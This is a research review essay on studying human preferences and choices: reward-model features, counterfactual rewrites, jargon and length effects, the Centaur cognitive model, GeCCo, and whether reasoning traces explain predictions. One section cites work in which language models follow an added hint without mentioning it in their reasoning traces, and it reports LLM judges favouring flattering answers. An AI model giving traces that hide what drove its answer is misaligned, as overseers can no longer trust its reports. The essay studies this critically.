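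Even a match in the right direction would be subject to the usual doubts about self-reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, whose 1,396 participants first said how important they found seven qualities, such as being factual or safe. Participants were not asked about length, yet it had the strongest association with the ratings they then gave to answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after controlling for the model that wrote it and other features of the text. People also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who writes that they chose an answer because it was informative may therefore be accurately reporting an impression that its length helped create.

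More specific comments were more revealing. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. The study's rules for detecting such requests missed most of them, so the finding applies mainly to people who complained explicitly.

For the third check, three machine learning researchers who had not worked on WIMHF read 47 of the most predictive descriptions. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful for understanding what people prefer. In Wang's terms, these ratings support the claim that the hypotheses are plausible, but not that they explain anything.

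Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. When each method's features were tested together, 43 of WIMHF's 50 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be vaguer, such as one about addressing the request "with creativity and clarity". Like the similar count for headlines, this count doesn't show whether any of the features cause people to prefer an answer.

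In a footnote to the paper, the authors say they cannot be sure that the features causally affect people's preferences. They add that a feature doesn't have to be causal for a model to learn it. This matters to developers because a reward model trained on a misleading correlation will still reward the correlated feature.

### Why answers about sustainability lose

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a change in win rate of −34 points, so they win only about a third of the time against equally long answers that don't. Movva and colleagues doubt that dislike of environmentalism is the main explanation, because 75% of the people who judged the answers describe themselves as politically centre or left.

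Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and came to a different view. They think the answers that promoted sustainability lost because it was irrelevant to what people had asked. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt, and the losing answer advised renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. A beginner wanted help building a website. The winning answer began with the site's purpose and audience, while the losing one recommended a host that runs on renewable energy.

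Other results from the same dataset fit this explanation. Answers also did worse when they emphasised community, technology or an economic angle, and those with cultural or spiritual reflections did 25 points worse. Answers that gave direct, practical suggestions, without reframing the question as an ethical or social one, did 36 points better. People seem to have disliked almost any theme the model imposed on their question. The model had been prompted to give answers with diverse values, which is probably why it brought up renewable energy with someone who wanted a website.

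Political views still play some part. The size of the penalty differed significantly between political groups and between countries. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much the coefficient varies between individuals, and found a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients are normally distributed, as their model assumes, about 90% of people penalise answers about sustainability and 10% favour them, so the penalty is hard to attribute to a conservative minority.

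One of the three published examples fits less well. Someone asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the losing answer said that less commuting reduces carbon emissions. That point is relevant, though perhaps less important than flexibility, which the winning answer discussed.

The regression does not show which explanation is right, because it controls for length but not for whether an answer addresses the question. A researcher could test this by looking only at questions about the environment, where the penalty should shrink or reverse if irrelevance is the cause. The researcher could also add a sentence on renting to a good answer about formal outfits. If the answer still wins about as often as before, people don't mind sustainability when they also get what they asked for.

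Nothing in these choices would train a reward model to make the distinction, so it may learn that mentioning sustainability is bad and penalise a good answer about home insulation. A hypothesis that names only the topic would be wrong in the same way, even though it would pass a test on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

### Features that help in one dataset and hurt in another

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. Several features had opposite effects on different datasets. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and less likely to win on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena but had the largest negative effect of any feature on PRISM. Inverse Constitutional AI found a similar reversal. A principle favouring answers that "emphasize neutrality over providing information"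 matched 58.0% of the relevant choices on PRISM but 40.8% on Chatbot Arena.

The datasets differ in much more than who did the judging, so we can't conclude from them that Reddit users like jokes more than the other judges do. People wrote the Reddit answers, while language models wrote those on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Reddit's preferences are votes on comments in a public forum, and PRISM's come from participants whom researchers had encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion. The same reader may like a joke in a thread about cooking and dislike one in a conversation about religion. Showing the same pairs of answers to Reddit users and to people from the other datasets would reveal whether their tastes differ.

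Effects can also differ between people within a dataset, so a claim that is true on average can be false for many of them. On Community Alignment, writing answers in paragraphs rather than lists had the largest negative effect, at −48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of people prefer paragraphs. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a closer split. For a user with average tastes, an answer with a table has a 54% chance of beating the same answer without one, but 42% of users would prefer no table.

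### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

All the results so far come from answers that differ in many ways at once. The alternative is to make counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ in only one feature. A language model can produce thousands of these pairs cheaply, but it tends to change other features as well.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with the other kind of letter, and scored both versions with a reward model. One misspelled review began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see", but it also corrected the typos without being asked to, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions makes it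 look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the typos were responsible.

The correction is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review back to "It was great to see", and this version also scored −5.6. If *R* is the score, the corrected estimate for a text that originally has the feature is

$$R(\text{rewrite of the rewrite})-R(\text{rewrite}).$$

In this example, the corrected estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the right answer. GPT-4o has rewritten both versions, so both have lost their typos. Across the whole dataset, the corrected estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the team added, while the error from comparing originals with single rewrites grew as typos were added.

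Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the named feature. Typo corrections satisfy the first assumption because GPT-4o makes them in both directions, but changes in length often don't. If a model adds 20 words whenever it makes an answer more confident and removes 20 whenever it makes one more hesitant, the two rewritten versions will still differ by 20 words, and the estimate will still mix confidence with length. Researchers therefore need to compare the finished pairs on length and any other feature they can measure.

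Reber and colleagues tested their method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, not on people. For several reward models, the corrected effect of length was much smaller than the effect they found by simply comparing long and short answers.

### What people and reward models do with jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this double rewriting to test five features on both people and models: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of answers to 100 questions, with one answer having more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. The researchers recruited online participants to judge the first four features, but judged vagueness themselves because those questions required knowledge of language technology.

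Four reward models scored the same pairs. The table shows how often people and the reward models favoured the version with more of the feature. The figures for people exclude ties and split votes.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the jargon in answers and tried to keep everything else the same, the majority preferred the plainer version in about four pairs out of five. They also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The experiment was worth doing because a method that searched those data could reasonably propose that people like jargon. Expert answers may contain both jargon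 and better information, in which case people could be choosing them for the information despite the jargon.

The contrast is real, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 20.9% is the share of pairs in which most of the three raters picked the jargon version, and majorities exaggerate individual preferences. If each rater independently had a 30% chance of picking the jargon version, a majority would pick it in about 22% of pairs. The rewrites were also extreme. In one published example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The other version of each answer used language simple enough for a non-expert. Few natural pairs differ that much. The experiment shows that people dislike heavy jargon in answers to everyday questions, but they may not mind an occasional technical term.

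In the rewritten pairs, the majority preferred the shorter version about two times out of three. This is just as surprising, because longer answers often win elsewhere. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time, and only 9% of users prefer shorter answers.

One explanation is that naturally longer answers usually contain more information, whereas a model that has to lengthen an answer without changing anything else can only pad it. The answer's initial length may also matter. The median answer in PRISM had just 57 words, which left plenty of room for useful additions, while GPT-4o's answers in the experiment may already have been long enough. If these explanations are right, the hypothesis "people prefer longer answers" would have to specify what the extra words contain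 and how long the answer is to begin with.

The raters also disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The rate for length was 71.9%, which implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. The rate for jargon implies that all three agreed on about 32%.

Some of the pairs may differ in more than the feature they are meant to test. In the published example for length, the longer answer has technical terms and new details that the shorter one lacks, such as advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. The paper also prints the same instruction for removing list structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the team used that instruction, the pairs for list structure are unreliable.

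Reward models are an unreliable substitute for people in testing hypotheses, since they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all the pairs. Language models acting as judges were no more reliable. They favoured the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A researcher who tested the hypothesis about length on reward models to save money would have confirmed it, but people's choices in the same pairs suggest the opposite. Other researchers try to explain the reward models themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, learns its explanations from how a reward model's preferences change when the answers change. These explanations are useful for finding faults in a reward model, but they apply to people only where the model and people agree.

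### Other ways to handle imperfect rewrites

Another safeguard, besides double rewriting, is to compare the effect of an edit with the effect of a paraphrase. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) do this in *Compared to What?* because changing a feature of a text also changes its wording. When they changed the patient's gender in questions from a medical exam, a language model changed its prediction 14.9% of the time. Models also change their predictions when a question is merely paraphrased, so they compared this rate with the rate for paraphrases that alter about as much of the text. By this standard, they consider it unwarranted to conclude that the model was especially sensitive to gender. The same method did detect a small gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from their biographies, so it doesn't reject every apparent effect.

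Yang and colleagues studied models, but researchers could use the same control with people. Some raters would compare an answer with a version that has more jargon, and others would compare an answer with a paraphrase that has the same amount of jargon. If raters rejected the paraphrases as often as the versions with more jargon, they would be reacting to something about rewritten text in general.

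*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) combines discovery and intervention in one pipeline. It uses sparse autoencoders to identify features that might matter, then to steer a language model to write texts with more or less of each one. Because a text carries the feature of interest together with everything else about it, simple comparisons of these texts give badly biased estimates. The team corrects for this with a statistical adjustment, covariate residualization. This approach addresses a weakness of WIMHF, which finds only correlations. However, the adjustment can't correct for a difference that the researchers have failed to represent.

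### Testing a friendlier tone on people

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, ran a preregistered experiment with 200 human raters. The experiment studied receptiveness, which means showing that one has considered the other person's view, even while disagreeing. The material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team selected 100 replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, half written by people and half by language models, and had a model rewrite each one to be more receptive without changing the verdict.

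Raters scored the original and the rewrite on a seven-point scale of quality. On average, rewrites scored 1.50 points higher than the originals for replies by people, but only 0.13 points higher for replies by models. The rewrites were almost exactly as long as the originals, so length can't explain either result. Among raters who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the gain for replies by people was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, so sympathy for the person asking can't explain that gain either.

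Isley and colleagues suggest that the difference between 1.50 and 0.13 arose because models' replies were already receptive, which left less to gain, even though rewriting increased measured receptiveness by similar amounts (2.70 standard deviations for people's replies and 2.20 for models'). They also asked raters which version the person would be more likely to listen to, on a scale from −2 for the original to +2 for the rewrite. The preference for the rewrite fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original, and the models' originals were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the people's. This difference in the originals accounts for 0.49 points (0.35 × 1.4) of the 0.76-point gap in preference between people's and models' replies.

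Some of the rest may come from the rewriting itself. When a language model rewrites a blunt Reddit comment, it may also improve the grammar and flow, and Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the versions may differ in fluency. A model rewriting its own reply has much less to improve, so the smaller effect may better estimate how much receptiveness adds to a reply that is already well written.

Changing the tone can also change the substance. When Isley and colleagues prompted two models to be more receptive, the models' verdicts shifted towards the user's side. The verdicts stayed nearly the same when each model wrote its reply first and then revised the tone. In the experiment, the team used only replies that kept their verdict, but they compared each rewrite with the original text rather than with a second rewrite. If the same model turned each receptive reply back into a blunt one, and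 raters saw those two versions, most of the difference in fluency would disappear.

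## Models that predict choices and then explain them

Reward models predict which answers people will prefer, but don't explain why. Psychologists have begun to build systems that predict decisions and also offer an account of how people make them. Accurate predictions make such an account more convincing, even when the predictions don't depend on it.

### Two simple choice tasks

Most of this work uses much simpler choices than those between headlines or chatbot answers, so researchers can list everything that differs between the options. In a risky-choice task, people choose between options with stated payoffs and probabilities. In an example from *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), option A pays 27 dollars for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of paying 25 dollars and a 10% chance of paying 92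 dollars.

The expected value of an option is its average payoff over many repetitions. For option B it is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70, so a person who cared only about expected value would choose B. A person who dislikes uncertainty might take the certain $27.

In the other task, people choose between two products that four experts have rated, and they know how reliable each expert is. The table shows one pair, where 1 is a positive rating.

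| Expert | Reliability | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 1 | 1 |

Someone using the take-the-best strategy consults the experts in order of reliability and stops at the first one who rates the products differently. Here that is expert 1, so they choose A. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "one-reason" rule because a single rating settles each choice. Someone who tallies counts the positive ratings and chooses B by three to two. Someone using weighted addition adds up the reliabilities of the experts who rated each product positively. Product A gets 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and product B gets 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so they also choose B.

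Picking A in this example is some evidence that a person uses take-the-best. Someone who picks B could be using either of the other strategies, and no amount of data from pairs like this one would distinguish between them.

### Predicting choices in 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on English transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The transcripts describe the task, what each participant saw and which keys they pressed. Only errors in predicting the participants' responses counted in training.

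The team kept 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

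Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so the team also changed the experiments. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had two, and tried logic questions, which the training data did not include. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three cases.

Critics have questioned how Centaur achieves this accuracy. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it did best. They deleted the instructions in one version, replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time in another, and kept only the participant's earlier key presses in a third. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the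 four when it had only the key presses. However, it did significantly better with the original text in every case.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test with the letter J is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the transcripts still showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor of those participants should have predicted those keys despite the instruction. The result with only key presses is more worrying, because Centaur beat specialised models on two tasks without any information about what the participants were choosing between.

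Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of this test. They trained smaller models on the same transcripts and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. Deleting the instructions removed only 16% of the models' gain over guessing, which fits what Liu and Ding found. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape", the predictions became slightly worse than guessing. When the models were given little more than past key presses, their predictions were worse still. On average, then, these models do rely on the content of the experiments, though some of the drop may have occurred because the altered text was strange. The test did not include Centaur.

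Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. When Centaur predicts, it sees the participant's real earlier choices, which keep its predictions from drifting away from that person's behaviour. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that when Centaur generated whole sequences of choices, they looked much less human than its predictions had suggested. The paper also reports that in a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept following outdated rules far more than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

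### Learning from what a simple theory misses

Centaur can help researchers improve theories of how people choose, although it doesn't explain those choices itself. When a simple theory gets a choice wrong, either the theory has left something out or the person chose on a whim. If a stronger model predicted the same choice correctly, the theory probably missed a pattern. In scientific regret minimisation, researchers collect the choices that a strong predictor gets right and a simple theory gets wrong, look for what these choices have in common, and revise the theory.

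Binz and colleagues tried this on the choices between rated products. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, to explain the participants' behaviour. They picked one of several proposals. It combined two of the known strategies, with people counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert only if there is a tie.

The team turned this rule into a formula and compared models using the Akaike information criterion,

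$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,$$

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices. Lower is better. The rule had an AIC of 181.7, which beat take-the-best, tallying and weighted addition but was far behind Centaur's 72.5.

They then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert favoured it. In all six published examples, expert 1 disagreed with experts 2 and 3, as in the table above, and the participant sided with expert 1. The original rule can't produce such choices because it uses reliability only to break ties. The team replaced it with a weighted average of tallying and take-the-best, which lowered the AIC to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

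The revised theory is readable and describes the data better. But the researchers wrote the revision after inspecting the errors it had to fix, and the AIC's penalty for extra parameters doesn't correct for that, so a strict test would use new choices. The method also depends on why the predictor was right. Suppose a participant tends to alternate between the two keys, and the predictor has learned this from their earlier responses. A researcher who studied only the ratings in those trials could add a rule about experts to explain choices that came from this habit.

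Centaur was a suitable reference here partly because its training data included this task, as Jagadish and colleagues confirm. Oh and Gobet would trust their own models to show how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but only in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

### Theories written as code

In the product study, people had to turn DeepSeek-R1's sentence into a formula. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, instead have a language model write the formula, as a short computer program. Code leaves less room for vagueness than prose because a program has to give a definite probability for every choice.

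Their system, GeCCo, gives a language model a description of the task, some participants' choices and a template. The model writes three programs, each expressing a different theory. GeCCo fits the programs' parameters to a second set of data, scores the programs, and returns the best one so far to the model with a request for better ones. After ten rounds, the researchers compare the best program with the best published theory on a third set of data. They refit the parameters at this stage, so this comparison tests the program's form rather than predictions fixed in advance.

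On the product task, the best program gave product A the value

$$V(A)=\sum_i a_i\,r_i\,\gamma^{\,i-1},$$

where *aᵢ* is expert *i*'s rating, *rᵢ* is that expert's reliability, and *γ* is a discount on the less reliable experts. If *γ* is 1, this is weighted addition. If *γ* is close to 0, only the first expert who distinguishes the products matters, which is take-the-best. In the example, expert 4 rates both products positively and cancels out. Expert 1 adds 0.9 to A, and experts 2 and 3 add 0.8*γ* + 0.7*γ*² to B. A person with a *γ* of 0.5 therefore favours A, by 0.9 to 0.575, and a person with a *γ* above about 0.7 favours B.

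Rmus and colleagues scored models with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L,$$

which is like the AIC but has a penalty that grows with the number of choices, *n*. The program averaged 39.4, compared with 52.0 for the best theory from the original study, which estimates a separate weight for each expert. Much of the advantage may come from the penalty. For a participant who made 100 choices, having three fewer parameters lowers the BIC by 3 × ln 100, or 13.8, which is more than the whole difference. Simulated choices from the two models also resembled people's choices about equally well. The program's achievement is to describe people about as well with fewer parameters, which is valuable, but it isn't evidence that they discount experts in this way.

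Two new theories of the same task both do well. One mixes tallying with take-the-best, and the other discounts the less reliable experts. Two questions could separate them. In the first, expert 1 favours one product while experts 2 and 3 favour the other. In the second, only experts 3 and 4 oppose expert 1. The mixture theory predicts the same behaviour in both, because expert 1 is the most reliable and is outnumbered two to one each time. Under the discount theory, someone with a *γ* of 0.8 would side against expert 1 in the first question (0.9 to 1.09) and with expert 1 in the second (0.9 to 0.76).

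Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, point out that a program can also score well by using the outcomes of later trials, which the person could not have known. Their system, DisCo, scrambles the later data and rejects any program whose current prediction changes. It also rejects programs that read the choice they are supposed to predict. Without these checks, the search tended to produce programs that broke the rules of the task and that no participant could have been following, however well they fitted the data.

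### Adding what people say as they choose

Several programs often fit the same choices, so Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, also gave GeCCo transcripts of people's reasoning. They used data from 72 people who had spoken their thoughts aloud while making 19 risky choices. GeCCo searched for a program twice for each person, once using only the choices and once using both the choices and the transcript.

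The transcripts produced a statistically significant average improvement in fit to ten choices withheld from the language model, though the fit did not improve for 29 of the 72 participants. The transcripts also changed the family of the best program for 50 participants (69.4%). The most common change was from a program that compared the two options directly to one that first calculated an overall value for each.

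The ten choices were not strictly held out, because GeCCo used them to score candidates during the search and the researchers used them again to pick the best of ten runs. Both conditions had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still reasonable. The transcripts' contribution is less clear, because Xie and colleagues did not try giving GeCCo another participant's transcript. If that person's remarks about gains and probabilities helped as much, the benefit would come from better general ideas about risky choice rather than from information about how the original participant decided.

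The 69.4% rate at which the family changed also needs a baseline. The study doesn't report how often two searches that both ignored the transcripts would end in different families, which might be common with so few choices per person. Unless that rate is much lower than 69.4%, the changes of family are little evidence that the transcripts affected the search.

### Training a model to reason before it predicts

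Zhu and colleagues wanted the same model to predict choices and explain them. They used choices13k, a dataset of risky choices, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. They aimed to predict the share of people who chose each option, not individual choices.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the more successful ones likelier. For each problem, the model wrote 12 attempts, each with a reasoning trace followed by a prediction. The main reward for an attempt was

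$$R=1-|\text{predicted share}-\text{actual share}|.$$

If 71% of people chose option B and an attempt predicted 60%, the reward was 0.89. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true of people.

Training cut the typical error on the test problems from about 26 percentage points to 12. Versions of the same model trained to predict without reasoning were just as accurate, so the traces were not necessary for good predictions, but they do offer an explanation. They included calculations of expected value and references to people's tendency to avoid risk. Loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) and a preference for certainty came up less often. Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, found the trained model's traces more reasonable than the original model's in 61.5% of comparisons.

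That is a test of plausibility. Zhu and colleagues ran a better test, in which they replaced the human choices with artificial ones that depended only on how many payoffs each option could have. For example, two thirds of these imaginary people would choose an option with one possible payoff over an option with two, whatever the amounts. The model learned to predict the share of people choosing each option with an average error of only about 3 percentage points. If its traces described the source of the choices, they should have mentioned little besides this complexity. But complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the mechanisms that the traces mentioned.

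In another test, the artificial people always chose the option with the higher expected value. The traces correctly focused on expected value but sometimes also mentioned risk aversion, which had no effect on these choices.

Zhu and colleagues see these tests as evidence that the traces adapt to the data, and the traces do adapt. The researchers attribute the leftover mechanisms to the prompt, in which the model was told to think as a psychologist about human choices. That is probably right, but the model received the same prompt with the real data. When a trace from the real data mentions loss aversion, we therefore can't tell whether the mention comes from the data or the prompt.

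### The model's reasons and the person's

A reasoning trace may misdescribe how the model arrived at its prediction. Even if it describes that process accurately, it may be wrong about how people choose.

There is a good deal of evidence for the first problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question and the model often followed the hint without mentioning it in the trace. It also cites work showing that models can keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

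Their own study measures how much each step of a trace matters. They cut the trace off just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

$$\text{importance}=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{trace with the step})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{trace before it}).$$

Du and colleagues studied small models solving maths problems. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, using similar words each time. The first check made no difference, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the traces could identify the important steps only somewhat better than a simple baseline. A psychologist who reads traces about gambles faces the same difficulty, because the step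 that mentions loss aversion may have had no effect on the model's prediction.

A trace that omits something may still be accurate in what it includes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a trace may leave out an influential cue because the model had limited room to reason. The omission is still a problem for anyone who wants to find every driver.

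Zhu and colleagues tested whether the traces affected the predictions by swapping them between the original and trained models. When the original model continued from the trained model's trace, its mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.021. When the trained model continued from the original model's trace, its error rose from 0.015 to 0.070. These changes show that the text affects the predictions. However, the team removed only the final numerical prediction from each trace, and the traces often ended by weighing the factors and indicating which option most people would choose. The second model may simply have followed that conclusion. Deleting only the sentences about loss aversion would be a better test of whether those sentences affected the prediction.

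Even a trace that passed every such test would show only how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a model calculates that option B is worth $31.70 and uses this number to predict, correctly, that most people will choose B. Those people may have done no calculation and simply liked the idea of winning $92.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a premium one, with cues that framed the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested a treat, and people shift in the same direction. According to a leading theory of human choice, this happens because people buying a treat care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the team could measure these sensitivities, only 26%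 of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The models' choices therefore shifted as people's do, but mostly without the changes in sensitivity that, under the theory, cause the shift in people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast holds only if the theory is right about people.

### What it would take to explain a choice by loss aversion

Wang distinguishes explaining a choice from predicting or rationalising it, and sets four requirements for saying that a model has explained a choice. Researchers must state what the explanation is supposed to identify, such as a preference, a rule or what people paid attention to. They must show that it succeeds where a merely plausible story would fail. Their evidence must suit the claim, so a claim about attention might need eye tracking, while a claim about a rule needs cases where rival rules predict different choices. And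 they must limit their conclusion to the task and people they tested.

Most of the work is ruling out explanations that are merely plausible. Wang lists several systems that could produce them. One predicts choices and has a separate narrator add reasons, another writes its reasons after being told the outcome, a third repeats textbook psychology whenever a gamble appears, and a fourth has learned to write whatever judges find convincing. If any of these systems would pass a test, passing it is not evidence of explanation. The volunteers' ratings in Zhu and colleagues' study fail this standard because all of these systems could write reasonable-looking traces.

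Wang applies the requirements to risky-choice studies like this one, using loss aversion as the example. The claim has to be about loss aversion specifically, not a general dislike of risk, which can lead to the same choices. Wang calls for pairs of gambles that separate the two, and these are easy to construct. In each row below, the gamble has two equally likely outcomes and the same expected value as the certain option.

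| Certain option | Gamble | Prediction if people only dislike risk | Prediction if people are only loss-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10 dollars | Gain 20 or nothing | Certain option | No preference |
| Nothing | Gain 10 or lose 10 | Certain option | Certain option |
| Lose 10 dollars | Lose 20 or nothing | Certain option | No preference |

The three gambles are equally risky, since the two results are always 20 dollars apart. A person who dislikes that spread should avoid all three. If loss aversion makes a loss count twice as much as an equal gain, the gamble in the middle row is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, which is worse than nothing. The first row has no losses to double, and in the last row every result is a loss, so doubling changes both options equally. Loss aversion alone therefore predicts a strong preference in the middle row and none in the others. Someone who cares only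 about expected value should have no preference in any row.

Real people may be both loss-averse and risk-averse, in which case they should avoid the first gamble somewhat and the second one more. They may also not treat zero as the starting point. Someone who already regards the certain 10 dollars as theirs could see "nothing" in the first row as a loss. Researchers can test this by giving people 10 dollars and then offering them the middle row. People end up with 10 dollars if they decline, or with 20 or nothing if they gamble, as in the first row. A person who cares only about final amounts should choose the same way in both versions. A loss-averse person who counts from the 10 dollars in hand should be more cautious in the version with a possible loss.

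These gambles also help to exclude the narrator that knows the outcome. Once it learns what someone chose in the first row, it can attribute taking the certain 10 dollars to a fear of losing money, or gambling to the appeal of the larger prize. Researchers should collect the explanation first, use it to predict the choices in all three rows, and only then look at what people chose. A system that repeats textbook psychology is harder to exclude, because the textbook predictions may be correct. It would fail with a mixed group of simulated choosers, some loss-averse and others only risk-averse, if it gave the same explanation for all of them.

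If a model's account passed all these tests, researchers could say that loss aversion helps explain how these participants chose between gambles of this size. They couldn't yet extend that explanation to people choosing a pension, or claim that the model explains decisions in general.

### Is prediction enough?

Some researchers think this standard is the wrong one. Wang discusses the view that predicting behaviour is a central scientific achievement in itself, and that an opaque model that predicts well may be more useful than an intelligible theory that does not. Centaur's results provide some support for this view. In the task with an added third option, a slight change from the original experiment, Centaur scored 0.42. The specialised model, which embodied an explicit and easily understood theory of how people learn, generalised poorly, scoring 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 of random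 guessing.

In the card-sorting test, though, the specialised model did better. Centaur's accuracy on familiar tasks did not predict where it would fail. This may not matter to a publisher who only wants to know which of two headlines will win next week, but anyone who wants to change people's choices still needs to know what causes them.

Others take a practical view and count a rationale as an explanation if it helps a person understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this use of rationales, but it is different from identifying why someone chose as they did.

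A model's explanation could be tested the same way psychologists test people's reports of their own reasons. This would answer those who object that people's reports are no better, so it is unfair to ask more of a model. Psychologists compare those reports with the guesses of well-informed observers, as Morris and colleagues did, and the narrator could serve as the observer for a model. If the narrator had read the same choices and its stories predicted new choices as well as the model's explanation did, the explanation would have added nothing.

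## An automated system that runs experiments on human choice

The most direct way to compare the mixture and discount theories of the product task is to show people pairs of products for which the theories make different predictions. Murphy (2026) argues more generally in *Model Discovery Agent* that experiments can separate explanations that passive observations cannot.

In June 2026, Jagadish and colleagues released AutoCog (short for Automated Cognitive Scientist), which runs experiments on human choice with paid participants. The researchers decide at the start what kinds of experiment it may run, what form a theory may take and which two theories it begins with. Language models then design the experiments, judge the theories and write new ones without any researcher intervening.

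### One cycle

A theory in AutoCog consists of a description in words and a short program that gives the probability of each choice. The program contains adjustable numbers, each with a permitted range, and every simulated participant gets their own values from those ranges.

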